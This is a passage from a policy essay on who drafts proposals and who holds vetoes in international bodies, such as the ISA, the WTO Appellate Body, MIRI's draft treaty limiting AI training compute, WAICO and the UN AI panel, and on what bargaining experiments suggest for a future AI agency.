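In July 2026 the Council extended that association's contract and two others, again as the Commission recommended. One of the others belongs to Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The ISA was conducting an inquiry into possible breaches by contractors, and NORI was challenging the procedure before an international tribunal. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), France, Germany and several other governments insisted that NORI's extension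 should not prejudge the inquiry, but they did not block it. These extensions are only weak evidence of the Commission's power, because the treaty already obliges the Council to extend a contract when the contractor has tried in good faith to meet its terms.

### Can mining start before there are rules?

The treaty contains a second default that favours miners. A country whose company intends to apply for approval of a mining plan can ask the Council to finish the mining regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan. Nauru, a Pacific island state, made this request for NORI in June 2021, and the Council had not finished the regulations when the deadline passed on 9 July 2023.

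Together, the two defaults could let mining begin without regulations, even if most of the Council opposed it. The Council agreed in March 2023 that commercial mining should not take place without regulations. It also noted that the Commission has no duty to recommend either approval or rejection, as Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) records in a legal opinion. But this left open what the Council would do if the Commission recommended a plan anyway.

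Opponents of early mining looked for ways around the voting rule, such as extending the 60 days until the regulations were ready. *Co-Facilitators' Second Briefing Note* (Verbist and Tan, 2023), by the Belgian and Singaporean officials who led talks on the question, summarises the arguments. Some delegations observed that the treaty puts no limit on an extension. Others replied that the power to extend exists for practical delays, such as when the Council can't meet until its next session, and can't be used to postpone a decision indefinitely. The treaty doesn't specify whether an extension is a question of procedure, which a simple majority could decide. If it is, a majority too small to reject a plan could keep delaying it.

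Another idea was to instruct the Commission to report on the plan without recommending approval, which would restore the ordinary voting rule. According to Pew's notes on the March 2023 session, a dozen countries supported this, including Brazil, France and Germany, while nine had concerns, including China, Japan, Norway and Nauru. Supporters rely on a clause that lets the Council give the Commission guidelines and directives. Critics answer that the Council can't use directives to stop the Commission from doing the job the treaty gives it.

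Pew argues mainly from the purpose of the voting rule. In the 1992 record, the negotiators expected the Council to write the regulations, the Commission to apply them, and the Council to confirm the result. Without regulations, the Commission has to make up its own criteria, and its judgment binds the body it is supposed to serve. This persuasively explains why governments agreed to the rule. But the two-year clause covers the case of missing regulations, and some delegations call it a "circuit breaker" against deadlock in the Council. Their case has strong support in the text, although even they accept that the Council could reject a plan that breaks the treaty's other requirements.

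The Council put off the question in July 2023, deciding that if an application arrived, it would discuss what to do before the Commission finished its review (International Seabed Authority (2023)). Two years later, the draft mining regulations still had the automatic-approval clause in square brackets (*Comments on the draft exploitation regulations* (2025)). Deleting the clause would not end automatic approval, because the 1994 treaty contains the same rule.

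By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause on seabed mining, and the regulations were still unfinished. Those countries would struggle to reject a favourable recommendation, since they would need the support of three of the four biggest investors. They can block the regulations much more easily, because the Council adopts them by consensus. But since July 2023, blocking the regulations has not been guaranteed to prevent mining.

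Nobody had tested this rule by July 2026, because the ISA had not received a mining application. In March 2025 the American arm of The Metals Company announced that it would apply under American law instead. The United States has never joined the seabed treaty, and in July 2026 it told the Council that it had so far only announced that it had received such applications. A company that can get a licence elsewhere has less need for a favourable recommendation, even one that the Council would find hard to reject.

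### Trade rulings that the loser can't block

The WTO went further than the ISA by having some decisions take effect unless every member agrees to reject them. Under the earlier GATT system, a panel's ruling on a trade dispute became binding only if every member, including the losing government, agreed to adopt it. From the early 1980s, losing governments increasingly blocked rulings against them.

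The Uruguay Round reversed the rule. Under the new rule, members adopt a report from a panel or from the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, unless they decide by consensus not to (Adinolfi 2019). To block a report, the losing government would have to persuade every other member to reject it, including the government that won, so adoption became automatic.

The members also reversed the rule for setting up a panel. Under WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), a government can block the first request, but the panel is set up at the next meeting where the complaint comes up unless everyone agrees otherwise. On 24 November 2026, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on additional US duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on Brazilian goods (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United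 States* (2026)). If Brazil asks again, the United States can't block the panel alone.

Under the reversed rule, trade judges need only one government to prefer their report to no report, and in any dispute with a winner, the winning government does. Their reports therefore don't have to fall within the unanimity winset, the set of outcomes that every government prefers to no report.

The remaining limit is a legal one, that rulings "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations under the trade agreements. Before 1995, a government that thought a panel had ignored this limit could block the panel's report. Afterwards, it could appeal, but it could no longer block the result if it thought the Appellate Body had also gone too far.

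### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

The United States made that complaint. Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a report for the US Congress, list its objections: the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, treated its earlier decisions as binding precedent, let former members finish cases, and read new obligations into the agreements, especially on subsidies and anti-dumping duties. Some other governments shared these concerns. The Appellate Body's defenders blamed vague treaty wording and a lack of resources, and argued that a government's dislike of a ruling doesn't prove that the judges exceeded their powers.

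The WTO's members had reversed the consensus rule for adopting reports, but they still appointed Appellate Body members by ordinary consensus, which left the United States with a veto over appointments. It used that veto sparingly at first. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing "abstract discussions" in the body's opinions, though members later filled that seat. The first Trump administration then blocked every appointment as terms expired. On 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. The Biden administration continued to block appointments, and all seven seats are now empty.

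Panels still issue reports, but the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Hart and Murrill explain that the WTO then can't adopt the report, unless the parties agree to treat it as final, and can't authorise the winner to retaliate. By blocking appointments, the United States gave the old veto back to every losing government, including those that lose to the United States.

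The United States has used that veto itself. On 24 February 2026 it appealed a panel ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time at the same meeting. By 24 November it had blocked them 102 times, and 132 members were sponsoring the proposal to fill the seats. The United States said it had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body creating new rights and obligations between 2000 and 2019. It also refused to let the body resume work while members discuss reform.

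The reversed rule still formally applies. At a meeting in April 2026, the United States joined a consensus that let two governments keep talking without losing their rights over a panel report. It noted that the members would later consider the report under the "negative consensus decision rule", unless one of the parties appealed first (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). China and Türkiye have likewise postponed a decision on a report about Türkiye's measures on Chinese electric vehicles, most recently until 17 December. The winner in such a case has good reason to bargain, because an appeal would leave it without an enforceable ruling.

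#### The missing default

Colombia, which speaks for the 132 members, argues that governments have a legal duty to fill vacancies as they arise. But nothing happens automatically when they don't. The WTO's members did provide a default for the panels that hear cases first. If the parties can't agree on panelists within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to appoint them. This helps explain why panels have kept working and the Appellate Body has not.

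The EU and several other members set up an arrangement in 2020 to get around the block by sending appeals to arbitrators, but it covers only disputes between governments that have joined, and the United States hasn't. *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) acknowledges that the WTO as a whole has not guaranteed a binding appeal since December 2019.

*Breaking the impasse of appointing members of the WTO Appellate Body* proposes that members fill some of the seats by majority vote in the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences. Other seats would stay empty, to ease worries about weakening consensus and losing leverage for reform. With 132 sponsors, the appointments would probably win a majority. But outvoting the United States wouldn't make it comply with the rulings that followed, and many governments value their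 own vetoes too much to set that precedent.

### Negative approval on the AI scale

Suppose an AI agency adopts negative approval. A secretariat recommends limits, which take effect after 60 days unless members reject them. As before, the United States' preferred limit is 30 and China's is 50.

If one objection is enough to reject a recommendation, each government can object to whatever it would have voted against. As long as both governments read the recommendations and use their vetoes, the drafter faces the same winset as under unanimity, which is empty when the status quo is 35.

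The drafter gains only when a government stays silent about a text it dislikes. The government might miss the deadline, or it might not want the blame for objecting openly. If objecting is as unpleasant for each government as a policy 5 points further from its ideal, and the status quo is 35, the United States will let 40 stand and China will let 30 stand. The drafter can therefore move the limits by up to 5 points in either direction.

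Ordinary consensus also treats silence as consent, so this gain isn't unique to negative approval. Negative approval mainly adds a deadline, so a text can take effect even if members never meet or can't agree on an agenda. A great power that cares about the subject may lose little by objecting, as seems to have been true of the United States over the Appellate Body.

The results are very different if both governments must object to stop a recommendation. The table gives the range of limits a drafter could set, assuming that an indifferent government stays silent.

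| Status quo | One objection rejects | One objection rejects, but objecting costs 5 points | Both must object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10–50 | 5–55 | 10–90 |
| 25 | 25–35 | 20–40 | 25–75 |
| 35 | no change | 30–40 | 25–65 |

With the status quo at 35, a drafter who wants very strict limits can recommend 65. The United States objects, but China doesn't, because 65 is no further from its ideal than 35 is. A drafter who wants weak limits can recommend 25, which the United States lets through over China's objection. The rule ends gridlock by removing each power's veto, so the United States could end up 35 points from the policy it wants instead of 5, and China 25 points instead of 15.

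The two governments could limit this if the rules let them amend a recommendation jointly. Only drafts in the Pareto set, from 30 to 50, would then stand. The drafter would still have a wide choice, whereas under unanimity the drafter could change nothing.

It would also matter whose objections counted. If the agency copied the WTO and let a recommendation stand unless every member objected, one small country that wanted limits at 80 could save a recommendation of 80 that the United States and China both opposed. The two powers would surely insist that their joint objection be enough to reject it.

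China and the United States might accept such a rule for routine technical updates, where a bad decision does little harm and delay does more. For the limits, each would want to know who the drafter was. With the status quo at 35, a drafter who shared China's views could secure a limit of 50 and one who shared America's could secure 30, so choosing the drafter would largely settle the policy. If that choice required consensus, either government could leave the post empty, as the United States did with the Appellate Body. The charter could prevent this by keeping the incumbent in office until members agreed on a successor, but then the two governments would be giving up a second veto.

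## Who drafts in existing and proposed AI bodies

No international organisation can yet limit how powerful an AI system a country may build. The closest thing to a charter for such a body is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would each have a veto, and a director-general would do most of the technical drafting. Two AI bodies took shape in 2026, one in Shanghai and one at the United Nations, but neither has the job of setting such limits, and no government has a veto in either.

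### The draft superintelligence agreement

MIRI expects superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods to end in catastrophe, most likely human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a fifteen-article treaty to stop anyone from building it until it can be done safely. They concede that governments don't yet want such a treaty and describe their numbers as best guesses.

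The treaty limits the computation used to train an AI model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval in advance. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

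Two organs would run the treaty. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide policy, adopt the budget and appoint the Director-General. The Director-General would head the Coalition Technical Body, which would track AI chips, test models and maintain the technical rules. Other countries could join the treaty, but they would get no vote on the Council unless its members agreed to admit them. They could suggest amendments through the Director-General, but the Council could ignore them.

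#### Is one objection enough?

A single Council member can block a change. Article III requires consensus for the Council's own decisions: "If consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." It also gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. Article XIV lets the technical body "change specific definitions and implementation methods" subject to "the Executive Council's veto power", which could mean that only the Council as a whole can veto. But Scher and colleagues explain in their notes on Article III that any Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

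The treaty is less clear about what happens if both governments stay silent. In Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that the Council must then adopt them. In Article IV it "may modify" the training thresholds, which suggests that a change takes effect unless somebody objects. MIRI's *Summary* supports the second reading, since it describes a technical body that updates the thresholds as needed and Council members who can veto its decisions. The treaty would then work by negative approval, and one objection would be enough to reject a change.

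The draft sets no deadline for objecting, whereas governments at the International Seabed Authority normally have 60 days to reject a mining plan. If a Council member can object at any time, one government could cancel a new threshold years later, and companies would have trouble knowing which rules to plan for. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes, which could include a deadline.

#### One threshold change by each route

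Article XIII lets the technical body test newly trained models, and these tests "will inform whether the thresholds" need to change. Suppose a test shows that a model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP can do much of an AI researcher's work. Suppose also that the Director-General wants to lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, and that China agrees but the United States doesn't.

Under the ordinary procedure, the Director-General proposes the new ceiling, the United States vetoes it, and the ceiling stays at 10²⁴. The Director-General can then propose a smaller cut. The United States can't rewrite the proposal alone, but the two governments can rewrite it together, because the Council may adopt anything they both want.

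Under the emergency route in Article III, the Director-General can change the training thresholds immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". In this case, the ceiling drops from 10²⁴ to 10²³ that day and stays there for thirty days. Keeping it there longer requires the Council's approval, which either government can refuse. An emergency change lapses if the Council does nothing, whereas an ordinary change probably stands. Here the United States refuses, so the ceiling returns to 10²⁴ on day 31.

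It's also uncertain whether the United States could stop the emergency change sooner. The thirty-day clause implies that it couldn't, but the general veto over the technical body's decisions has no exception for emergencies. If the veto applied from the first day, the emergency power would be nearly worthless against a determined opponent. The power is meant to allow a quick response, because a data centre with ten thousand H100s could in principle finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, long before two governments had agreed on a new ceiling.

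Even on the generous reading, the thirty days do little to help the Director-General make a change permanent. When they end, each government compares the new limit with the old one, just as it would have at the start. On the invented scale from the first section, with the old limits at 10, the United States at 30 and China at 50, both would approve keeping an emergency limit of 45, but the United States would let one of 60 lapse. The Director-General gains only if the governments learn something in the meantime, or if companies adapt and stop complaining. The EU's ban on returning Russia's reserves is a much stronger device, because it stays in force until governments agree to end it.

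The last route is a formal amendment, which Article XIV reserves for changes to the treaty's purposes or structure. Amendments "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council", so the United States can block this route too. The other member countries receive the text and an explanation, but they don't vote on it.

| Type of decision | Who writes the proposal | Who can stop it | If the Council does nothing |
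|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold change | Technical body, through the Director-General | Either government | Probably takes effect |
| Emergency threshold change | Director-General | Either government, after thirty days | Lapses after thirty days |
| Amendment | Council | Either government | Not adopted |
| Exemption for a safe use, such as medical AI | Technical body, if the Director-General judges it safe | Either government | Probably takes effect |
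| One training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The country where it would take place | Either government's inspectors | Run can't start unless both sets of inspectors approve |

#### Approving training runs one at a time

The United States has now blocked every route to the lower ceiling, but China could still get most of what it wants by refusing individual runs. Under Article IV, no run above 10²² FLOP can start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing. Either "may withhold approval or require modifications", and the draft doesn't restrict their reasons for refusing. Chinese inspectors could therefore refuse every run above 10²³ FLOP, in the United States as well as in China, which would in effect impose the lower ceiling on everyone.

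If the two governments disagree about changing a threshold, the old number stays, but if they disagree about a single training run, it cannot go ahead. Either government can therefore tighten the limits on large runs by itself, but loosening them takes both. That suits MIRI's aims, though using the power would be risky. If China used it, the United States could respond by refusing every Chinese run, and a treaty under which each side blocked the other's training might not last long. Leaving would be hard, however, because a country must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it goes.

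Disagreement has the opposite effect on training runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²² FLOP two years from now would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²² FLOP today. The treaty would slow this by restricting research on algorithms, but Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may continue. If the Director-General proposed a lower threshold to keep pace and one government objected, the models that could be trained without supervision would become more capable every year.

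This drift would eventually give the Director-General more room to draft. In the first section's example, no proposal could pass when the limits were at 35, because that lay between the American ideal point of 30 and the Chinese one of 50. If technical progress weakened the limits until they were equivalent to 25, both governments would accept anything between 25 and 35. But the deadlock would end only after the limits had become weaker than either government wanted.

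The emergency power matters most in these unsupervised areas, where neither government has inspectors who can refuse. Besides the training thresholds, it covers the size of the chip clusters that countries must declare and the boundaries of forbidden research. The draft doesn't make clear who would write the permanent rule on research. Article III doesn't list research among the subjects for ordinary proposals. Article VIII gives the work to a division of the technical body in which every member country has a representative, but it includes no voting rule for those representatives.

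#### How independent the Director-General would be

Whether the Director-General would know more than the veto holders depends on which of two articles prevails. Under Article XIII, the technical body tests models that other governments can't examine without the owner's permission, and it "may provide a summary" of the results. But Article X requires it to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If Article X prevails, the Director-General will know much more than the smaller members but hardly more than the two governments that can veto.

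The Director-General can also publish detailed findings when doing so may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A government that vetoed a lower ceiling might then have to defend its decision to people who had read the test results. That could make some vetoes politically harder, though the American experience at the WTO suggests that a great power can put up with criticism for years.

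The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. Article III requires consensus for all the Council's "proactive" decisions, which presumably include appointment and recall. A government that opposed the Director-General couldn't dismiss them alone, but it could refuse a second term or block a successor. The draft has no provision for a vacancy. Because the technical body makes its proposals "through the Director-General", a vacancy could halt both ordinary and emergency changes, much as blocked appointments ended appeals at the WTO. The budget has a similar weakness, since the two governments fund it and must both agree on it.

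The recall rule also leaves a loophole. The treaty text doesn't stop the Director-General from reissuing an expired emergency order on day 31. A government that objected would need the other government's consent to recall the Director-General, or even to get the Council to rule that the order broke the treaty. With one government's support, the Director-General might keep an emergency limit in place for months. Both governments would probably insist on closing this loophole before signing.

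### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and representatives of 28 other countries signed a treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan were among the signatories, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam as signing on 31 July. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, report that WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the treaty.

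WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, summarises its tasks as matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, building members' skills, and aligning their technical standards and governance rules. WAICO has only two main organs, a Council that takes the decisions and a Secretariat.

The Council elects its chair at a yearly meeting, paying attention to geographical balance. Magliveras, noting that the treaty gives no details of the chair's powers, expects the Council's rules of procedure to supply them. Those rules will probably also settle whether the chair, the Secretariat or any member can put forward a text. Very few countries may write the rules, because the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. As the host and the first to ratify, China is likely to have a large say.

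#### How many votes a decision takes

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that proves impossible "after every effort has been exhausted", it can adopt a proposal by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. At least two thirds of all members must attend.

Magliveras calculates that if all 29 original signatories joined, any 13 of them could carry a decision, but the correct number is 14. A quorum is two thirds of the members, so at least 20 of the 29, and if all 20 take part, a proposal needs two thirds of their votes. Magliveras also warns that if WAICO had just three members, one vote could be enough. Two members would make a quorum, but if both voted, both would have to be in favour.

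| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum votes | Votes needed if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Abstentions could lower these numbers if WAICO, like most UN bodies, doesn't count them as votes. With three members, one vote would then be enough if only two attended and one of them abstained.

China has no veto in WAICO. If all 38 founding members joined and voted, blocking a proposal would take 13 of them. A drafter could therefore ignore the 12 most reluctant governments, and the prospect of a vote would discourage them from holding up a consensus.

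China's willingness to do without a veto is only weak evidence of what it would accept in an agency that limited AI. WAICO's tasks threaten no member's AI industry, most of its members have good relations with China, and the United States isn't a member. Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day adopt binding rules for AI without a new treaty. Members would then have more reason to care about the voting rule, although any of them could leave with a year's notice.

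### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI in August 2025, in Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 candidates, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American objection would have blocked the panel in a body with vetoes, but the Assembly makes such decisions by majority.

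Each year the panel produces a summary report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can describe what a new kind of model can do and how different safeguards have worked, but it can't recommend that governments adopt a particular limit, and nothing happens automatically when it finds a danger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is similarly limited, but governments must approve its summary line by line, which the resolution doesn't require for the AI panel. The AI panel's scientists therefore have more control over their text, though governments have less of a stake in it.

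The panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue, which met for the first time in July 2026. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who write the summary of the meeting. Their summary is a chair's text in the weakest sense, since it records a discussion and binds nobody, so a government that dislikes it has no need to veto it.

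The co-chairs will have a harder job at the second session, in 2027, when they are also meant to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. But the result will only feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024. Magliveras points out that the two UN bodies can't produce binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI. Governments would have to change the panel's mandate to have it draft one.

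### What the United States and China say they want

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejects efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that a good future with AI depends on independent, sovereign nations and cooperation between them, not on bureaucratic management. When the UN General Assembly voted on the scientific panel, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence.

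These objections resemble the American view that the WTO's secretariat should administer and leave the agenda to members. Taken literally, they would rule out MIRI's Director-General, who could change the limits on American companies for thirty days without asking the US government. A veto over everything else might not be enough to win American support, since the United States voted against a panel that can't make recommendations. It might prefer a small agreement with China to anything under the UN, since it has complained mostly about international officials and less about bargains between governments.

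China presents its position as support for multilateralism and for poorer countries. In an article on the plans for WAICO, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes a style of governance based on "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit" and says the organisation answers a call from developing countries to close the gap in access to digital technology. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to 曹 and 孙, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November that it would concentrate on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries.

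China's statements about WAICO focus on access and development and don't propose a limit on how capable AI may become. They are also hard to reconcile with MIRI's two-member Council, which would give no vote to the developing countries China says it speaks for. Still, China has long held a veto in the UN Security Council while calling for poorer countries to have more influence. It could probably accept the same contradiction in an AI agency if it thought the limits served its interests.

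In May 2026 OpenAI backed an international AI body that the United States would lead and China would join. As leader, the United States would presumably have a large part in the drafting, which might ease some US worries about international officials. China would then have a strong reason to demand a veto, or at least a say in who did the drafting.

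## Choosing between a director-general, a scientific panel and a rotating chair for an AI agency

If the United States and China each held a veto in an AI agency, who drafts its proposals would be one of the main questions still open. Dunkel, a director-general, shaped a treaty that more than 100 governments joined. Antarctic scientists recommend catch limits that governments usually adopt unchanged. Talks chaired by host governments collapsed in Copenhagen but produced the Paris Agreement. None of these drafters could persuade a great power that preferred the status quo to every proposal on offer. They differed more in how they handled other causes of deadlock, so it helps to separate those causes before comparing the candidates.

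### Three kinds of deadlock

Sometimes no outcome is acceptable to every veto holder. This seems to be true of Pakistan and the other nuclear powers over fissile material. It is also true of the two governments on the AI scale when the limits stand at 35, the United States wants 30 and China wants 50. A drafter can look for a second issue to add to the text. Otherwise, something outside the text has to change, such as what governments believe about the danger or what happens to them if they refuse.

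In other deadlocks, an outcome acceptable to all exists, but nobody finds it because governments hide how far they would go. This probably happened at Copenhagen, since most of what failed there passed in Cancún a year later. Drafting can achieve the most in this kind of deadlock, through the brokerage that Tallberg describes.

Governments can also struggle to agree when too many outcomes are acceptable to all of them. With the limits at 10, both powers would accept anything between 10 and 50, but each has a reason to hold out for its favourite. Almost any drafter, even one chosen by lot, can help by putting a single text to a vote. Dunkel did this for hundreds of technical questions in the Uruguay Round. However, the drafter also decides who gains.

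An AI agency might well face all of these deadlocks. If both powers wanted stricter limits than the current ones, the agency's early arguments would be about which of many improvements to adopt. After any agreement between 30 and 50, no further change would be acceptable, so the drafter would have the most influence over the first agreement.

### What it is worth to know the powers' limits

An invented example shows how much a drafter loses by guessing. The status quo is 10, and the drafter wants the strictest limits that will pass but can make only one offer. The more reluctant power has some highest figure it would accept. The drafter knows only that this figure is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 60. A proposal *p* in that range then passes with probability (60 − *p*)/40 and, if it passes, gains *p* − 10 points. The expected gain is

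(*p* − 10)(60 − *p*)/40,

which is largest when *p* is 35, halfway between 10 and 60. That proposal passes 62.5 percent of the time, for an expected gain of 15.6 points. A drafter who knew the exact figure would gain 30 points on average.

| Drafter | Proposal | Chance of passing | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the strictest limits, knows only the range | 35 | 62.5% | 15.6 |
| Wants the strictest limits, knows whether the figure is above or below 40 | 40 or 25 | 87.5% | 20.6 |
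| Wants the strictest limits, knows the exact figure | the exact figure | 100% | 30 |
| Wants limits of 25, knows only the range | 25 | 87.5% | 13.1 |

When the proposal of 35 fails, the agency stays at 10 even though both powers would have accepted 20. If the drafter learns just whether the figure is above or below 40, failures drop from three in eight to one in eight. Choosing a drafter who wants only 25 has the same effect. If the main goal is to avoid deadlock, a drafter's moderate aims can therefore make up for a lack of information.

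The drafter's aims also affect what governments will disclose. A drafter who wants the strictest limits, and knows the strictest limit a reluctant power would accept, will propose exactly that limit. This leaves the power no better off than before, so it would be foolish to tell such a drafter the truth. It has less to fear from a drafter with moderate aims, so a moderate drafter may also be better informed.

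### How much of the drafter's advantage survives in the laboratory

The example assumes that a government accepts any text that leaves it even slightly better off. People in experiments demand more than that, particularly when each has a veto.

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had 48 Oxford students bargain in groups of three over how to divide £20. Every member wrote a proposal and voted on all three, and a computer picked one proposal to count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10 percent and the group tried again. Half the students decided by majority and half by unanimity. They played 15 periods, with new groups each time. In theory, proposers offer just enough to win the votes they need, and the first proposal always passes.

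| | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share for the proposer | 69–70% | 38–40% |
| Share proposers asked for | about 60% when they left one member out | 31–40% in nearly all cases |
| Proposals that passed in the first round | 87% | 70% |
| Offers at the predicted level that members rejected | 48% | 64% |

An equal split would give each student about 33 percent. In theory, a proposer under unanimity should get only five to seven points more, and just 11 percent of proposers asked for that much. Under majority rule the predicted advantage is far larger, and proposers who left one member out claimed roughly three quarters of it. Most of them had to learn to leave a member out. In the first period about half the proposals were equal three-way splits, but in the last ten periods more than three quarters offered one member nothing.

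Every division of the money was better for the group than endless refusal, so the difficulty was choosing among many acceptable outcomes. Even so, three in ten proposals failed under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg suggest that a member who refuses under majority rule risks getting nothing in the next proposal, while a member with a veto can refuse safely. But in the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow into a second round, the refusing member's average offer rose by only 16 pence, from 28 percent of £20 to 32 percent of £18.

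The experiment is a better guide to a rotating chair than to a director-general. The proposer's predicted advantage was small because anyone who rejected a proposal might write the next one. A permanent drafter who made every proposal should in theory get much more. But the students rejected many offers that were close to an equal share, so a great power probably wouldn't accept a text that left it with almost nothing, as a Chinese draft of just under 50 would leave the United States.

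Miller and Vanberg (2014) later varied the size of the group. They traced the higher failure rate in larger groups and under unanimity partly to the number of people who must agree, and partly to the many people who reject anything below an equal share. A council of two powers would avoid the problem of numbers but not the insistence on equal shares. Tremewan and Vanberg came closer to real talks by dropping the fixed order of proposals and votes, and again found longer delays under unanimity.

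Secrecy probably makes things worse. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) models a proposer who seeks the votes of two people, each of whom alone knows what they would get if talks failed. The proposer has to offer more for each vote under unanimity than under majority rule, because each voter gains by appearing hard to satisfy.

Language models have also played such games. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), they changed the status quo in 15 of 24 runs with conflicting interests under majority rule, but in only two under unanimity. In a separate set of 60 games under unanimity, each played with and without vote counts, 26 reached an agreement that benefited everyone only when the models also received the counts, and one did so only without them. These results come from models rather than diplomats, but they fit the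 idea that information about what others will accept can help parties reach agreements that vetoes would otherwise prevent.

### The three candidates compared

| | Director-general | Scientific panel | Rotating chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what each power would accept | Good, if both powers confide | Poor | Fair after a year, poor after a month |
| Own preferences | Usually more cooperation, so stricter limits | Varied, and hard to separate from the science | Those of the chair's government |
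| Trust from both powers | Low in Washington | Higher for facts than for recommended limits | Depends on whose turn it is |
| Time in office | Several years | Permanent body with changing members | Weeks to a year |
| Exposure to capture through appointment | High, if each power can block a candidate | Low if an outsider picks many members, high if governments send them | Low, since the rota fills the post |

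#### A director-general

Dunkel's record is the best argument for a director-general. Like him, an AI agency's director-general could spend several years sounding out governments in private, with staff who understood the technology, and wouldn't have to hand the work to someone else halfway through.

The appointment is the main problem, since choosing the drafter could largely settle the limits. If the choice required consensus, the country that minded delay less would have more bargaining power. With the status quo at 10, the United States is 20 points from what it wants and China is 40 points away. An empty post would therefore hurt China more, and the United States could hold out for a candidate close to its own preference of 30.

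Reappointment gives the powers a second chance to apply pressure, because a director-general who wants another term has to avoid annoying either of them. A single, longer term would remove that incentive. But it wouldn't reduce American suspicion of international officials who set agendas, and that suspicion might rule out the director-general option.

How strong the office should be is a separate question. *Agenda-Setter Power Dynamics* (Bowen, Hwang and Krasa, 2020) models a permanent agenda setter who can try to impose its own policy when the other side refuses a proposal. Both sides learn from experience how likely this is to work. They compromise when the setter's perceived power is moderate, and reach gridlock when it seems very high or very low. A setter who expects to win has little reason to compromise, and the other side has little reason to do so if it expects the setter to fail.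 On this model, a limited emergency power like the thirty-day one in MIRI's draft could make agreement easier, while one that the director-general could renew indefinitely might make it harder.

#### A scientific panel

The strongest argument for a scientific panel is that shared facts can bring governments' positions closer together, as they have on many Antarctic catch limits. An AI panel could estimate what a model trained with a given amount of computation could do, and how well particular safeguards worked. An equally persuasive director-general would have a harder time changing governments' minds, because they would suspect the director-general of choosing facts to support the draft proposal.

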